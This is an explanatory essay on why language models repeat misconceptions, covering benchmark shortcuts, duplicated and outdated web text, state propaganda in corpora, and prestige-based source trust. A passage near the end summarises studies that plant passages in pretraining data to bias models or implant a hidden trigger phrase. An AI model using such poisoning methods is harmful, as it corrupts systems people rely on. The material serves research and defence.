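Some newer systems also search the web. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave four fairly small models ten Google results for each question, and the models chose the true answer 81% to 85% of the time. Their scores rose to between 83% and 89% when they looked for contradictions among the results and answered again. The researchers did not test the models without search, so we can't tell how much it helped. The effect of reasoning is also unclear. gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't, but the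 two models differ in many other ways.

Search can also introduce a misleading majority. Asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. On its second attempt, it answered that chewing gum is illegal too, because that claim appeared on several of the pages it had found.

### Can a model score well without knowing the answers?

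In the older multiple-choice version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could improve its chances by avoiding options that meant the same thing. The two-answer version removes this clue but leaves others.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negative words. It labelled 69% of answers correctly without seeing the questions. Negative words helped most, because correcting a misconception often means saying that something does not happen. The paper also cites a small language model that reached 83% after training on the pairs of answers alone. Liu and colleagues' models scored about the same when given the questions and ten search results. Those models may not have used the same clues, but a score in the low eighties is weak evidence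 that a model has learned the facts.

A classifier that learns these clues can do worse than chance when they favor the false answer. Namjoo and colleagues wrote new pairs in which the false answer was longer and more hedged, while the true one was a blunt positive statement. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the original benchmark, picked the true answer only 27% of the time. After training on 476 pairs chosen to remove most of the clues, its accuracy was 45%, still below chance.

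Models may also have seen the questions before. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA online and report that such exposure tends to raise scores. The benchmark's answers are also becoming outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) points out that nobody has systematically updated TruthfulQA as facts change.

A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles misconceptions that get less attention. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people's and models' responses to 28 statements about autism. The models, from GPT-4's generation, were wrong 45% of the time and the people 36%. The models did better on widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism. People did better on claims about everyday life, such as that autistic people have no empathy. About a fifth of the people surveyed were close to someone with autism,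 so they had evidence other than text.

### Truth and what sounds true

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on more text makes a model steadily better at telling truth from plausible error. They used Olmo 3 and Apertus, two open models whose developers had published many checkpoints (copies saved during training).

The researchers first showed a model easy statements with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. They then gave it a surprising but true statement, "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury." Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 Earth days, but 176 Earth days pass between one sunrise and the next. A model that judges a claim by how plausible it sounds should give "False" a higher probability than "True". The full test had 287 surprising truths and 277 items based on common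 misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles".

Accuracy rose and fell sharply from one checkpoint to another, even after the models had trained on trillions of tokens. Their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable, so they weren't losing and regaining general ability. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and found it in other tests too. In one, the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The largest Olmo 3 model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

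Larger models gave the tempting answer less often, but still switched back and forth on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which the model uses. They made results on the arithmetic test steadier by choosing which text to train on next, but didn't try this with the truth test.

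The easy examples fit both "say whether the claim is true" and "say whether the claim sounds true" equally well. A checkpoint that fails may therefore still contain the fact about Mercury but have picked up the wrong instruction. That would explain such quick reversals better than the model forgetting and relearning hundreds of facts. It would also mean that a base model's failure on a misconception doesn't prove it never learned the truth.

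### Do models treat common claims as truer?

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, looked for a link between how common a model estimates a claim to be and whether it accepts the claim. They took false statements about climate change that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V2 had each correctly called false, and reworded them in six ways to make them less certain. After this, the models no longer called them false about 25% of the time. For wordings such as "It is believed that", the figure was about 50%.

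The researchers also asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how often people make statements of that type. The models were less likely to label claims with higher ratings "false". For GPT-4o mini, the odds that a claim was not labeled "false" were about twice as high when its rating was ten points higher. For Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2, those odds were 28% and 61% higher, and the ratings explained very little of the variation in their answers.

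This correlation can't show that frequent exposure makes a model believe a claim. The ratings are the model's own guesses, and nobody compared them with counts from a training corpus. The wording could affect both measures. For example, "Some people believe the Earth is flat" is a common kind of statement, and it is true because it is about what people believe. The researchers also counted every response other than "false" as "not false", even if the model only repeated the question. A better test would vary how often a claim appears in the training text while keeping its wording fixed, as in the experiments with contradictory data.

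### Claims that spread because of what they say

A false claim can become common through copying or deliberate flooding, but also because people find it worth repeating. Cultural evolution researchers study this content bias with a version of the telephone game, in which each person retells a story they heard from the previous person. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five such studies with ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, and then to shorten the result again. They registered their predictions in advance, and all five main ones held.

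| What ChatGPT kept more of | Compared with | Difference in the share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 percentage points |
| Bad events on a journey | Good events | 12 points |
| Social information, such as a student's affair with a professor | The weather or a missed lecture | 32 points |
| Threats, such as a shoe that can cause sprained ankles | Other statements about the product | 52 points |
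| Negative, social or biologically strange events in invented myths | Other events | 8 points |

Most of these changes only removed details, which can make a summary one-sided without making it false. ChatGPT also resolved ambiguities, usually in favor of the more negative reading. In the journey story, for example, a man takes an old woman's bag, and the reader can't tell whether he is helping or robbing her. A summary that calls him a thief adds a claim that isn't in the original.

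Acerbi and Stubbersfield think that ChatGPT learned these preferences from text by people who share them. They didn't examine its training data, and post-training may have contributed. The request for a summary may have too, since someone summarizing a product report has good reason to mention the sprained ankles. If Acerbi and Stubbersfield are right, alarming claims have an advantage both when people write about them and when models summarize what people wrote. The claim that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer is one example, although we can't tell from its share of documents in Dolma why people repeat it.

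Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment on newer models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using chains of 50 steps and six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became, so this was not a replication of the earlier work. The results depended on the model and the instructions, and texts drifted towards a common endpoint more strongly when the instructions left more freedom. The paper also cites a study by Chuang and colleagues in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information. A model's content biases could therefore favour the truth in some settings.

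### When most documents are out of date

A claim can also be common because it used to be true. Suppose that A runs a company for eight years before B takes over, and that journalists publish 1,000 articles a year naming the chief executive. A year after the change, 8,000 of the 9,000 articles (89%) name A, and B needs another seven years to match that total. Every article was correct when it appeared, and every journalist may have checked independently. A model that reproduced these frequencies at a temperature of 1 would give the outdated answer 89% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise that to 98%.

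Evolutionary models predict that copying the majority will fail in this situation, and a corpus that keeps its old articles can adjust even more slowly than the populations in those models. Removing duplicates would not help. A model could use the articles' dates to work out who came later, but many passages state a fact without saying when it was true.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models did best on historical and timeless French trivia questions and worse on recent ones. It suggests that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat older facts more often.

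Some answers are outdated because the training data ended before the facts changed. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on people and companies whose roles had changed. Llama 2, with training data up to September 2022, named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still in office when the data ended, so no way of weighing the corpus could have produced the right answer. But when asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the data ended. In that case, the corpus may well have contained a more recent answer, and the model repeated an older one because it was more common.

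Models give outdated answers as confidently as correct ones. If almost every training document gives the same answer, there is little disagreement in the data to lower the model's confidence. Elbadry and colleagues compared facts that had changed since each model's training data ended with facts that had not. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of correctness picked out the changed one 49% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing. A classifier they trained on the model's internal numbers did so 80% to 93% of the time.

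A model can't have learned about events after its training data ended, so the classifier presumably detects signs that a fact is likely to change. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of its answers, using the classifier to choose which ones to check caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% when choosing by how often that kind of fact changes.

### What a base model learns and what an assistant says

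A base model (one that has only been pretrained) can contain information that it doesn't give when asked. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) showed this for the current year in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave base models phrases such as "In 2019 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". On average, the year at which the past tense stopped being more likely was within ten months of the end of the training data.

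For two sizes of Olmo 2, whose training data ended in December 2023, this method gave 2023 and 2024. Prompting the same base models for the current year gave average answers of 2011 and 2016. The most common year in the last part of their pretraining data was 2010. After supervised fine-tuning, both models output 2023, with about ten times the confidence.

Changing what an assistant says may leave what it learned in pretraining intact. When the researchers put a different year in a model's instructions, the model stated that year 94.6% of the time, but its tense matched the new year only 1.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on text with altered dates made the tense match in only one of eight models.

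Whether a model repeats a misconception may depend on the context. An assistant that says cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis can still predict the myth in a story or a forum post, and it must do so to model such text well. Even before chatbots, GPT-3's truthfulness on the same questions varied with the instructions that came before them. The effect of context may also partly explain why models supported disputed medical claims more often when the question assumed that the claim was true.

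## Does a corpus count people or repetitions?

A claim can also become common because a few people repeat it often or because many websites copy it. In pretraining, each passage that states an answer makes the model more likely to give it, even if the passage repeats an earlier one. But Condorcet's theorem is about sources, and someone who says the same thing ten times is still one source.

### Individuals and instances

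Morgan and colleagues distinguish between a majority of individuals and a majority of instances. Suppose that in a group of five, two people do A 25 times each and three people do B 10 times each. Most of the group prefers B, but an observer sees A 50 times and B only 30 times.

More generally, let *p* be the share of people who hold a view, and let *r* be how many times as often they express it as other people express theirs. (This *r* is a rate, not the reliability *r* in Condorcet's theorem.) The view's share of all instances is

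pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If 26% of people hold a view and express it three times as often as everyone else expresses the opposing view, it makes up 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.74), or 51%, of the statements in the corpus. More generally, if a fraction *p* of people hold a view and express it *r* times as often, counting people and counting statements give different majorities whenever *p* is between 1/(1 + *r*) and one half. The lower limit is 25% when *r* = 3 and about 9% when *r* = 10.

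Suppose 100 people formed their views independently and each had a 60% chance of being right. If they split 74–26, the larger group is almost certainly right. But if the smaller group writes three times as much per person, a model that matches the frequencies in their text will give the larger group's view only a 49% probability, and greedy decoding will produce the smaller group's view.

Repetition can change the outcome even when it doesn't create a false majority. In another of Morgan and colleagues' examples, 31% of people hold a view and express it 1.5 times as often as the others express theirs, so it makes up 40% of instances. If learners with a conformity strength of 1.5 count people, 23% of them adopt the view and it eventually dies out. If they count instances, 36% adopt it and it eventually takes over.

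Some people say more than others, often for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. Morgan and colleagues cite a study of 2.7 million Twitter users, in which a small core of very active users made extreme political views look more common than they were. They also cite research on Amazon reviews of cholesterol and weight-loss treatments. People who had good results tended to tell more people, so a treatment could look effective even if most users didn't benefit.

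Counting instances makes sense when each one is a fresh observation, such as a birdwatcher's report of what she sees each morning. If someone reads one article about fluoride and writes 30 posts about it, the posts are not 30 separate observations.

### How one source becomes many documents

Many training corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English corpus built from the archive, attributes duplicates to reprinted articles, templated pages and repeated crawling, in which the archive's software revisits a page and saves another copy. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) shows how common repeated crawling is. When the corpus's developers removed duplicates and kept the most recent copies, less than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained. A claim's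 raw frequency therefore depends partly on how often a program visited a page, regardless of how many people believe the claim.

Governments can also produce many documents from one source. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected news articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers, and articles from an official app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million such documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia and 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

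To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original data. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The experiment measured favourability, not accuracy, but it shows that a model can learn a single author's point of view from text that appeared under many newspapers' names.

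### The man who didn't invent the toaster

In February 2012, a university lecturer warned students not to rely on Wikipedia, mentioning a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex promptly replaced the friend's name with that of the classmate sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters. BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes what happened next.

The *Daily Mirror* included MacMasters' toaster in a list of great British inventions. A year after his first edit, Alex wrote a whole Wikipedia article about MacMasters and illustrated it with a photo of himself, edited to look Victorian. He kept adding ridiculous details. He told the BBC that when the media repeated them, "I would cite them, and they would become fact." More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and a Scottish primary school held a day of activities in his memory. A Scottish government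 website listed the electric toaster as an example of the nation's inventiveness. The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a 15-year-old noticed that the photo looked fake.

Anyone who counted sources before then would have found news reports, books and a Wikipedia article with plenty of references in agreement, but they all went back to one student who didn't know who invented the toaster. Wikipedia cited the press for claims that the press had taken from Wikipedia, so each new article made the story look better supported.

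### How deduplication works

Dataset builders remove many copies before training, a step called deduplication. In exact deduplication, software computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. *Olmo 3* removed 66% of its documents this way. But two copies of an article have different fingerprints if only the date at the top differs, so builders also look for approximate matches.

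Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long, so most builders use a shortcut called MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain how they applied it to FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Their software lists every run of five consecutive words in a document, turns each run into a number with a scrambling function, and records the smallest number. If two documents have a share *J* of all their distinct runs in common, the probability that their smallest numbers match is also *J*. The software repeats this with 112 functions, divides the results into 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. The probability of that is

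1 − (1 − J^8)^14

This is 5% for documents that share half of their runs, 77% for those that share three-quarters and over 99.9% for those that share 90%. The software then groups the duplicates into clusters and keeps one document from each. For *Olmo 3*, approximate matching removed 24% of the documents left after exact deduplication, leaving about a quarter of the original collection.

Suppose that 60 websites reprint a press release that states A, five bloggers retell it in their own words, and 15 people investigate separately and report B. The share of A depends on what we count:

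| What counts as one | For A | For B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document | 65 | 15 | 81% |
| Each document left after deduplication | 6 | 15 | 29% |
| Each origin | 1 | 15 | 6% |

Deduplication corrects most of the distortion, but it misses the bloggers' versions because they share few runs of words with the release. The books about MacMasters would survive for the same reason. A machine translation is even harder to detect, since it may share no words with the original. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a successor to FineWeb that covers over 1,000 languages. Each language was deduplicated separately, so the procedure would never compare an article with its translation.

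Removing copies can also remove evidence. If the 60 websites had each checked the press release before reprinting it, their agreement would have been some evidence that it was accurate, as in Barnett's example of the student who copies answers but corrects mistakes. Deduplication treats these websites the same as 60 that reprinted it automatically.

### When removing duplicates makes a corpus worse

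Early results suggested that builders should remove as many duplicates as possible. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that deduplication made training more efficient and made models memorize less text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reported that less aggressive deduplication led to worse models.

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots would improve their models. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting anything they had already kept from a newer one. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, but models trained on the remaining text were hardly better than models trained without deduplication.

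To find out why, they trained one model on the text this procedure had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. This makes sense because they had processed newer snapshots first. If a good page from 2013 was still online years later, they had already kept a newer copy, so what remained from 2013 was mostly pages that never reappeared.

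Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better. This removed copies within a snapshot, but a page that stayed online for years could appear many times in the corpus. Penedo and colleagues suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

*FineWeb2* deduplicated documents across all snapshots, which usually helped, but recorded how many copies each one had. In most of the languages it examined, its quality filters rejected documents with no copies and those with the most copies more often than documents in between, which tended to be better.

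The developers used these rejection rates to decide how often to repeat each document in training, which they call rehydration. Documents appeared ten times if their number of copies had the lowest rejection rate, and once if it had an above-average rate. This generally improved the models. An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues had given the most weight to documents with over 1,000 duplicates, which *FineWeb2* found were usually lower in quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a European Portuguese corpus, also gives copied documents extra weight but limits that weight for very large clusters, which are often spam.

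A moderate number of copies can therefore be a sign of quality. People are more likely to reprint a readable article or keep a useful page online than to preserve a list of keywords. Conformist copying doesn't capture this pattern because it favours the more common variant, however common it already is.

But the quality filters check features such as repeated words and punctuation, and the developers judged their models by general tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. None of this shows that the more widely copied side of a factual dispute is more often right. A well-written article about MacMasters would pass the filters and could receive extra weight for having been reprinted. In the press release example, repeating the release five times would raise the share of A from 29% to 40%.

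### Deliberate flooding

Some organizations deliberately publish the same claims in bulk. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, about 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles that year. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers, so the number of original sources is far smaller. Many researchers think the network is aimed at AI systems more than at human readers.

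Content from the Pravda network could reach chatbots through their training data or through the web searches they make before answering. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids* criticizes that report for not publishing all its prompts and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. The paper's own test of four chatbots found that only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of these citations came in answers to questions about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered. The paper concludes that chatbots cite Pravda when a search finds little else, which is called a data void.

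This is better evidence about search than about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, but roughly 40,000 a year later. The chatbots in the earlier test answered questions in April 2025, so they had probably learned little from those pages.

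Forty thousand pages are a tiny part of an archive with billions, but corpus frequency depends only on the passages relevant to a question. If nobody else writes about an alleged event, even 50 copied articles can make up 100% of the relevant passages. This kind of gap in coverage, called a data void, can therefore mislead a model during training as well as during a search.

DFRLab also looked for older propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model. When given the opening of a false story by the Russian broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that story at least 17 times. But the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers filter the archive before training, so a page's presence there doesn't mean a model has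 learned from it. And a model that can recite an article won't necessarily endorse its claims when asked about them.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small models on web text that included a few planted passages favouring one company over a rival. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 64% of comparisons, up from 53% without it. After fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations, the difference shrank to two percentage points. The effect faded less in the smallest models. Removing duplicate documents did not reduce the amount of planted text that got through the filters.

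*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. This held even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

However, the planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and no clean text showed what else should follow it. Every relevant example was therefore a planted one. A false claim about vaccines, by contrast, has to compete with many true ones. When Churina and colleagues trained models on conflicting versions of well-known facts, false answers became more common as the false versions' share of the new text rose. The result with planted documents therefore suggests that a larger corpus offers little protection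 on a subject that nobody else mentions, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can overturn a widely reported fact.

### What would a corpus have to record?

The number of times a claim appears in a corpus would approximate the number of independent sources for it only if the corpus recorded who wrote each passage, where its claims came from and when they first appeared.

If author names were reliable, developers could count each person once per claim. But many web pages have no named author, and one organization can publish under many names.

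Origins are harder to establish. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding the Pravda network's web addresses from its training data, which works when the addresses are known. But only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites, so a list of those sites would have missed most of them. *Fine PT-PT Web* describes software that can keep every duplicate and label it with the identity and size of its cluster, so later users can decide how much each copy should count. These labels show which documents are near-copies, but not which came first. Tracing the MacMasters story would also require a record of who took the claim from whom.

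Dates could have exposed that hoax much earlier. MacMasters had supposedly invented the toaster in 1893, but nobody had written about this before February 2012. Deduplication often discards such evidence. *Olmo 3* and *WanJuan-CC* give priority to the most recently crawled copy of a document, which helps when a page has been corrected or updated but hides how long the text has existed. Keeping the newest text with the date of its earliest known copy would preserve both the updates and the evidence of age.

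Even with all this information, counting separate origins would usually overestimate the number of independent sources, because people can make the same mistake without copying one another.

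## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

A learner who knows which sources are usually right can do better than one who counts them all equally. Language models can learn some of this. In experiments, they learned slightly more from a source whose earlier claims had agreed with the rest of their training data. But a source can agree with the rest of the data and still be wrong. Models and their developers also use popularity and formal writing as cues, and these can mislead too.

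People also have to choose whom to believe without being able to check, and they often go by reputation.

### Why people copy the prestigious

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the main theory in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Learners do best by copying skilled people, but this requires spending time with them, so learners offer respect and favours in return for access. A newcomer who can't tell who is skilled can see whom others defer to and copy that person. This only works if people defer freely, because deferring to a bully out of fear is no sign that he knows anything worth learning.

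*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of hunting. Large animals are scattered and luck matters a lot, so a few days' results are weak evidence of a hunter's skill. It is also hard to tell why a good hunter succeeds. He may make better bows, track better or sleep well, so a learner may copy all his habits, including wearing a useless magic charm.

The theory requires more skilled people to have more prestige, and the evidence for this is mixed. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters did better in an archery contest, pulled a bow harder and recognised more animal calls, although their eyesight was no better. But a study of the Tsimane in Bolivia found no link between being an important man in the village and knowing about medicinal plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that most of the men villagers named held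 formal positions, so the study partly measured power. They also object that the researchers treated the villagers' most common answer about each plant as correct, when it might have been wrong.

Experiments can measure skill more directly. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) ran a quiz in which players could copy someone else's answer. In the first round, players in most groups could see each other's scores when choosing whom to copy. In the second, players could look up how often others had copied each person. They relied on these counts when scores were hidden, but preferred the scores when they could see them.

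Other groups saw only random ID numbers in the first round, so being copied often was not a sign of skill. These players did not clearly prefer information about how often others had been copied to the ID numbers, although the estimate leaned that way. The three best players in the experiment were in these groups, and the others copied them only two, three and five times.

### How prestige loses touch with skill

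People may follow someone on a subject unrelated to what made that person famous. In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) tested this with a quiz on art, geography, languages and estimating weights. Players strongly preferred to copy those who had been popular on the same topic. But when they could choose only between popularity on another topic and a random ID number, they usually chose popularity.

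That was reasonable, because people who did well on one topic tended to do well on others. Second-round art scores had a correlation of 0.71 with first-round art scores and 0.38 with first-round weight-estimation scores. A general reputation can even be a better guide than a reputation on the topic itself. Players' overall scores predicted their later geography scores better than their earlier geography scores did, probably because the overall scores came from four times as many questions.

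A qualification in the right field doesn't guarantee that a source is reliable either. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite exploratory results suggesting that anti-vaccination messages are especially persuasive when they come from doctors. Prestige can also outlast the skill that earned it. In one Tsimane village, people still respected good hunters, but schooling and fluent Spanish had become more important for influence at village meetings.

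Success bias has a similar weakness, because what works for one person may fail for another. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (Smaldino and Pérez Velilla, 2025) gives the example of a wealthy white American who gets out of a speeding ticket by confidently questioning the police officer. A poor member of a minority who copied him might be arrested. In the paper's simulations, learners in a mixed population often did better by copying people like themselves, as long as visible signs of group membership were reliable.

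People can also gain prestige with little skill, because having followers attracts more followers. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people, in groups of ten, to judge whether a screen showed more blue or yellow dots. In each of 40 rounds, players gave their own answer and then chose someone to copy. They could see how often the group had copied each member, and how many of that member's last 1, 3, 5 or 10 answers had been right.

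Players who saw only one recent answer gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy, while those who saw ten gave it 0.4 times as much. Relying on prestige when other information is scarce fits the theory, but prestige was also least informative in the groups that saw only one recent answer. Its link with skill there was weak and uncertain, and several poor players became popular.

The pull of a player's prestige grew with the number of times others had copied them, raised to the power 2.76, so a player copied twice as often had nearly seven times the pull. This is like the conformist copying function, but applied to people instead of claims. In a simulation where nobody's beliefs were better than anyone else's and distance didn't matter, a power of 1.5 was enough to make the whole population defer to one person.

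Nakata and colleagues found a similar concentration in a simulated population of 100. Almost everyone copied the same individual, so their opinions amounted to a single source, and a random change in that individual's behaviour could switch nearly the whole population in one step.

### Prestige and success in dataset building

Developers have long used prestige to choose training data. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, Radford, Wu and colleagues collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Their paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describes the score as a sign that people found a page interesting, educational or just funny, but of these only being educational has much to do with accuracy.

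Developers also give some sources extra weight. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average, but on its filtered Common Crawl text only 0.44 times. A Wikipedia passage therefore had almost eight times the weight of one from the general web. That is probably a good choice on most subjects, though it gives Wikipedia's mistakes the same extra weight.

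Many developers now use classifiers to score every page for quality. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues trained one on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples from a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4 and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were ordinary web pages. The classifier learned which words were typical of the good examples, which did not have to be checked for truth. The developers then kept the 10% of pages that scored highest.

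This filter makes models better at general tests, but its effect on factual accuracy is less clear. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the same classifier to keep only the best 70% of the resulting corpus. A model trained on these pages scored 37.8% on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, compared with 35.2% for a model trained without the extra filtering. A third model, trained on 50% more text without the extra filtering, also scored 37.8%. With only about 800 questions and one training run per model, differences this small could be due to chance. The comparison also can't measure the benefit of the original filtering, because all three models shared it.

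The FineWeb developers built a classifier for educational value. They had Llama 3 70B rate about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller model to predict those ratings. Keeping only pages rated 3 or higher removed more than 90% of the text and raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%. Text that helps with exams probably contains many facts. But the rating measures how useful a page would be for teaching, so a clear lesson plan based on the unsupported theory of visual and auditory learners could also get a high rating.

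Quality filters also affect whose writing models learn from. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The filter also failed to distinguish news sites with a good record for factual accuracy from those with a poor one. Such a filter can therefore remove independent observers' accounts, especially of things that happen mostly in poorer or rural places, without removing many false claims.

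### Labelling pages with their source

Developers could instead keep more of the text and let the model learn what each source is good for. In standard pretraining, a model often can't see where a page came from. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on a mixture of useful facts and junk. The junk reduced how much useful knowledge the models stored, but the loss was smaller when every useful passage began with a special marker, like a web address, even though the models weren't told what it meant. However, the "useful" passages were about subjects that came up often, so the models had learned where to find facts worth memorizing, which is different from learning which sources are accurate.

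Gao and colleagues tried this with real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the name of the website at the top of each page. They left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without the names. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to catch up. A model trained without the final stage became too dependent on the names. When tested without them, it answered 28.8% of a set of hard school science questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model.

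The researchers could also change the model's answers by putting a website's address before a question. They compared Fact Monster, a trivia site, with 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts:

| Address before the question | Common-sense questions | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 69.6% | 43.2% |
| Fact Monster | 60.9% | 70.7% | 45.7% |
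| 4chan | 53.6% | 66.7% | 41.1% |

The model had evidently learned that different sites contain different kinds of text. This doesn't necessarily mean it trusted Fact Monster more, because a trivia site's address also suggests that a short, quiz-like answer should follow. The model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2% even when the researchers made up a suitable website for each test, so anyone who can choose the address can influence the answer.

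The names themselves may not matter much. Gao and colleagues replaced them with meaningless codes and concluded that their main role was to group pages from the same source. That would explain why broad labels are less useful, since a label such as "high quality" covers too many sites to reveal much about any of them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion without them, while labels for quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), such labels can help if they are detailed enough, but combining a detailed quality score with the address made little difference in the end.

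None of these experiments tested what a model does when two websites contradict each other. On TruthfulQA, the model trained with website names scored 38.5%, less than a percentage point above the two models trained with filtering or more text.

### Learning reliability from other documents

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another. The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

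For the first stage, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings of letters. The training data included questions and answers about these people, such as one stating that "xyz" was a queen. Separate documents defined who each string referred to, and each definition began with one of two meaningless tags standing for two sources. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, so xyz might be defined as Cleopatra, while those with the second tag never did, so a string whose answers described a British scientist might be defined as Socrates.

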